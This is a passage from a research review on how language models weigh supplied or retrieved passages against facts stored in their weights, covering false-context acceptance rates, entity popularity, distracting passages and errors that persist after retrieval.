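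Newer commercial models accept false passages about as readily. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 questions from PopQA. Shown one false sentence before the question, GPT-5.5 repeated the false answer 98 per cent of the time. In a variant that reminded the model of its earlier answer, it did so for 98.2 per cent of the facts it had got right without the sentence and 98.3 per cent of those it had got wrong. Only Llama 4 Maverick was clearly more likely to keep its answer when it had been right, accepting the false sentence for 57 per cent of its right answers and 83 per cent of its wrong ones. For most of these models, then, accepting a false passage is no evidence that the model lacked the fact.

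Whether a model follows a supplied document depends at least as much on the instruction as on what its weights contain. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document, all five followed it every time. When he told them to rely on their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the rate was 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 71 per cent for DeepSeek V3.

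Earlier studies seemed to disagree about how often models keep their own answer when a passage contradicts it. By Jeripity Venkata's account, Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept their answer about 47 per cent of the time, while Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models accepted the passage about 96 per cent of the time. He attributes the gap to differences in the passages. The 2021 study swapped one name in an existing text, which left clues to the original, while the 2024 study used fluent text written for the purpose. He did not vary the quality of the passages himself, but Fouilhé and colleagues made a similar comparison. When they replaced a bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models became more likely to accept the false claim, by 19 points in the median model.

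None of these experiments compares a neighbour's answer with an unrelated one, which would provide evidence about crosstalk. Most of the prompts for this comparison already exist, because Fouilhé and colleagues paired each country with nearly every other capital. Their set should include Slovenia with Bratislava, the capital of Slovakia, as well as Slovenia with Lima. But they grouped the countries by how common their names are, not by similarity.

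### Popularity and the benefit of retrieval

In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues introduced PopQA in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They found that the models of the time did badly on little-known entities, that larger models improved mainly on well-known ones, and that retrieval helped most where the models were weakest. They therefore proposed using the popularity of a question's subject to decide when to search for documents. A natural interpretation was that the documents supplied facts missing from the weights.

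Results from later models weaken that reading. Without documents, GPT-5.5 correctly answered 62 per cent of Jeripity Venkata's PopQA sample and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 52 per cent, although a third of the sample came from the least popular subjects. The small open models that Ruscio and Thompson tested did about half as well at best on their own selection of PopQA questions. Calderon and colleagues also found that strong models often fail to recall rare facts that they store, so a document about an obscure person may help by supplying a fact that the model stores but can't recall.

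A subject's popularity still predicts, to some extent, how strongly a model remembers a fact about it. When Jeripity Venkata let each model answer first and showed it the false sentence in the next turn, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer for 95 per cent of the least popular third of subjects and 71 per cent of the most popular third. Four of the five models showed a clear difference of this kind. The models may have resisted partly because their own answers were already in the conversation.

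Fouilhé and colleagues found that the frequency of a country's name, which they used as a measure of popularity, stopped mattering in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. They suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare facts firmly, or that their frequency measure doesn't match the training data. A simpler explanation is that these two models preferred the true capital 0 and 2 per cent of the time in the question-and-answer format, which leaves almost no variation for frequency to explain.

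Whether a contradicting passage persuades a model may also depend on how changeable the fact is. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the text of a conference keynote, reports that such passages persuaded models less often about changeable or disputed facts, and that changeability was a better predictor than popularity. The training text contains several versions of these facts, which the keynote calls a conflict within memory. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect in PopQA, where he measured changeability by the number of edits to an entity's Wikidata entry. But most of his questions concern stable facts, such as who directed a film, and people edit entries for many reasons besides a change in the fact.

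### Passages that leave the answer out

Fouilhé and colleagues also came close to testing passages without the answer when they inserted Wikipedia descriptions of countries, with the capital removed, between the false statement and the question. A description of the country in the question should help the model recall that country's capital, if the model has stored it. A description of the country whose capital the false statement names should support the false answer, if it leads the model to recall that capital.

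The first result is unclear because the main text reports that longer descriptions of the country in the question made false answers rarer in almost all Pythia models, while an appendix reports no apparent influence. Describing the other country made false answers more common, but not significantly more than describing an unrelated country did. This is weak evidence against interference from the other country's facts, because most of the paired countries have little in common and the false capital was already in the prompt.

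A cleaner version would use no false statement, start with questions that the model gets wrong, and give a neutral instruction. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was told to answer only from the context and was given three true but off-topic passages. The model declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it got about 84 per cent of the questions right with no passages and a different instruction, so most of those refusals were probably not due to missing knowledge.

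The other difficulty is that a model could infer an answer it hasn't stored. For example, it could work out Szeged from a passage mentioning that Tarvasy went to school by the river Tisza. The controls suggested earlier, a much smaller model or an invented name, would show how much can be inferred from the passage. A passage that doesn't contain the answer can also mislead a model. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a model that read a passage about a company's year 2018, which didn't mention fundraising, and answered that the company had raised no funds that December.

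The closest work on passages about a neighbour is *The Distracting Effect*, by Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025). They told models to answer from a passage or to abstain if it did not contain the answer, and measured the probability that the models failed to abstain. Some passages covered a closely related topic, such as one giving the birth date of Abraham Lincoln's son Robert when the question was when Lincoln himself was born. They found that irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were the most distracting, and that a second ranking step, meant to improve the results, made the top ones even more distracting. Retrieval seems to select the neighbours most likely to cause confusion.

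If the supplied page says the chemist was born in Debrecen and the model gives that as the physicist's birthplace, the error comes from the page. The test then measures how well the model reads, not whether two of its stored facts interfere. A test of interference would have to omit Debrecen from the page, so that any increase in that answer came from the weights. For the version that includes the birthplace, *MemFail* (2026) has a useful scoring rule, under which the model fails if it applies details from an essay about one person to another, but not if it answers from general knowledge. Even with Debrecen removed, the page could make that answer more or less likely, since it might also help the model notice that the question is about someone else.

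### Errors that survive a correct passage

If a passage adds only 0.3 to Szeged's score in the toy table, it corrects both errors where the model has stored the fact and neither error where it has not, because a stored fact already adds 0.4 to the score. So if a correct passage has a limited effect, errors should remain more often when the fact is missing than when it is stored.

Small models make poor use of passages. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, gave them passages that contained the correct answer. With these passages, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 14.6 per cent of the questions it had got wrong on its own (about 21 per cent with more lenient scoring) and only 58.4 per cent of those it had got right. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the questions the model got wrong on its own include blocked facts as well as missing ones. Some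 of the remaining errors may also not be failures to read, because a passage can contain the word "Szeged" without saying who was born there.

If a model still gets the fact wrong after reading the passage, its wrong answer could be a clue to the cause. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) separates errors in which the model repeats the answer it gave before seeing the passage from errors in which it picks up a wrong answer from the passage. A model that still answers Debrecen after reading "Szeged" must have strong support for Debrecen, whether from the chemist's fact, a habit or a false statement in its training text. This works only if the passage is true, because a model that keeps its answer despite a false passage may be right.

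Kim and colleagues sorted errors by whether any rewording corrected them, then applied external knowledge to them through three of their 14 methods. Among the errors that no rewording had corrected, these three methods corrected about 20 per cent of those they detected. They corrected a larger share of the other errors. Methods that act during or after generation corrected almost none of the errors that no rewording had corrected. The 20 per cent fell only a little when the researchers sorted the errors with more paraphrases. It should have fallen further if the three methods had mostly corrected errors that one more paraphrase would have corrected, so the added information probably accounted for some of the corrections.

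Yet 20 per cent is low for errors that supposedly come from missing knowledge. Kim and colleagues suggest that the result depends on whether the methods supplied the missing fact, but they report no check of this. The search could have found the fact a fifth of the time and the model always used it, or the search could have always found it and the model used it a fifth of the time. One of the three methods they classify as external knowledge also comes from a paper on knowledge editing, so the figure is not simply the success rate of putting the right page into a prompt.

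Search failures are common enough that they could explain much of the shortfall. Pandey's best retriever found a passage containing the answer among its top five results for only 16 per cent of the questions, and for none of a set about little-known PopQA subjects, but he searched only about 2 per cent of English Wikipedia. *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding* (2026) reports that in 149 of 200 failures of one retrieval system, the search had missed every document with the needed evidence. Searches are also most likely to miss the obscure facts that a model is most likely to lack, which would lower the correction rate for the errors that no rewording corrects.

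The other errors are also more likely to be corrected whatever the document contains, because by definition some change of prompt corrects them. Supplying an irrelevant page of the same length would be an easy way to control for this.

Checking whether the text states the fact is not hard. Amiraz and colleagues used a model trained to judge whether one text implies another, and *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding* includes a prompt that asks a language model whether the context is sufficient to answer the question. With such a check, researchers could rerun the comparison on only the errors where the supplied text contained the answer.

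Kim and colleagues thus ran something like the fourth test, but they sorted errors by how they responded to rewording, so facts blocked by a close neighbour can still look missing. The contradiction experiments start mostly from facts that models get right. Amiraz and colleagues did not sort their questions by what the models had stored, and Fouilhé and colleagues used passages without the answer only next to a false statement. Checking whether a model can complete the original page could provide better labels for all four tests. When a model can complete the physicist's fact there but gets it wrong when asked, the chemist's fact may be in the way. If so, a passage that distinguishes the two people should lead the model to answer Szeged more often than a passage about what they share.
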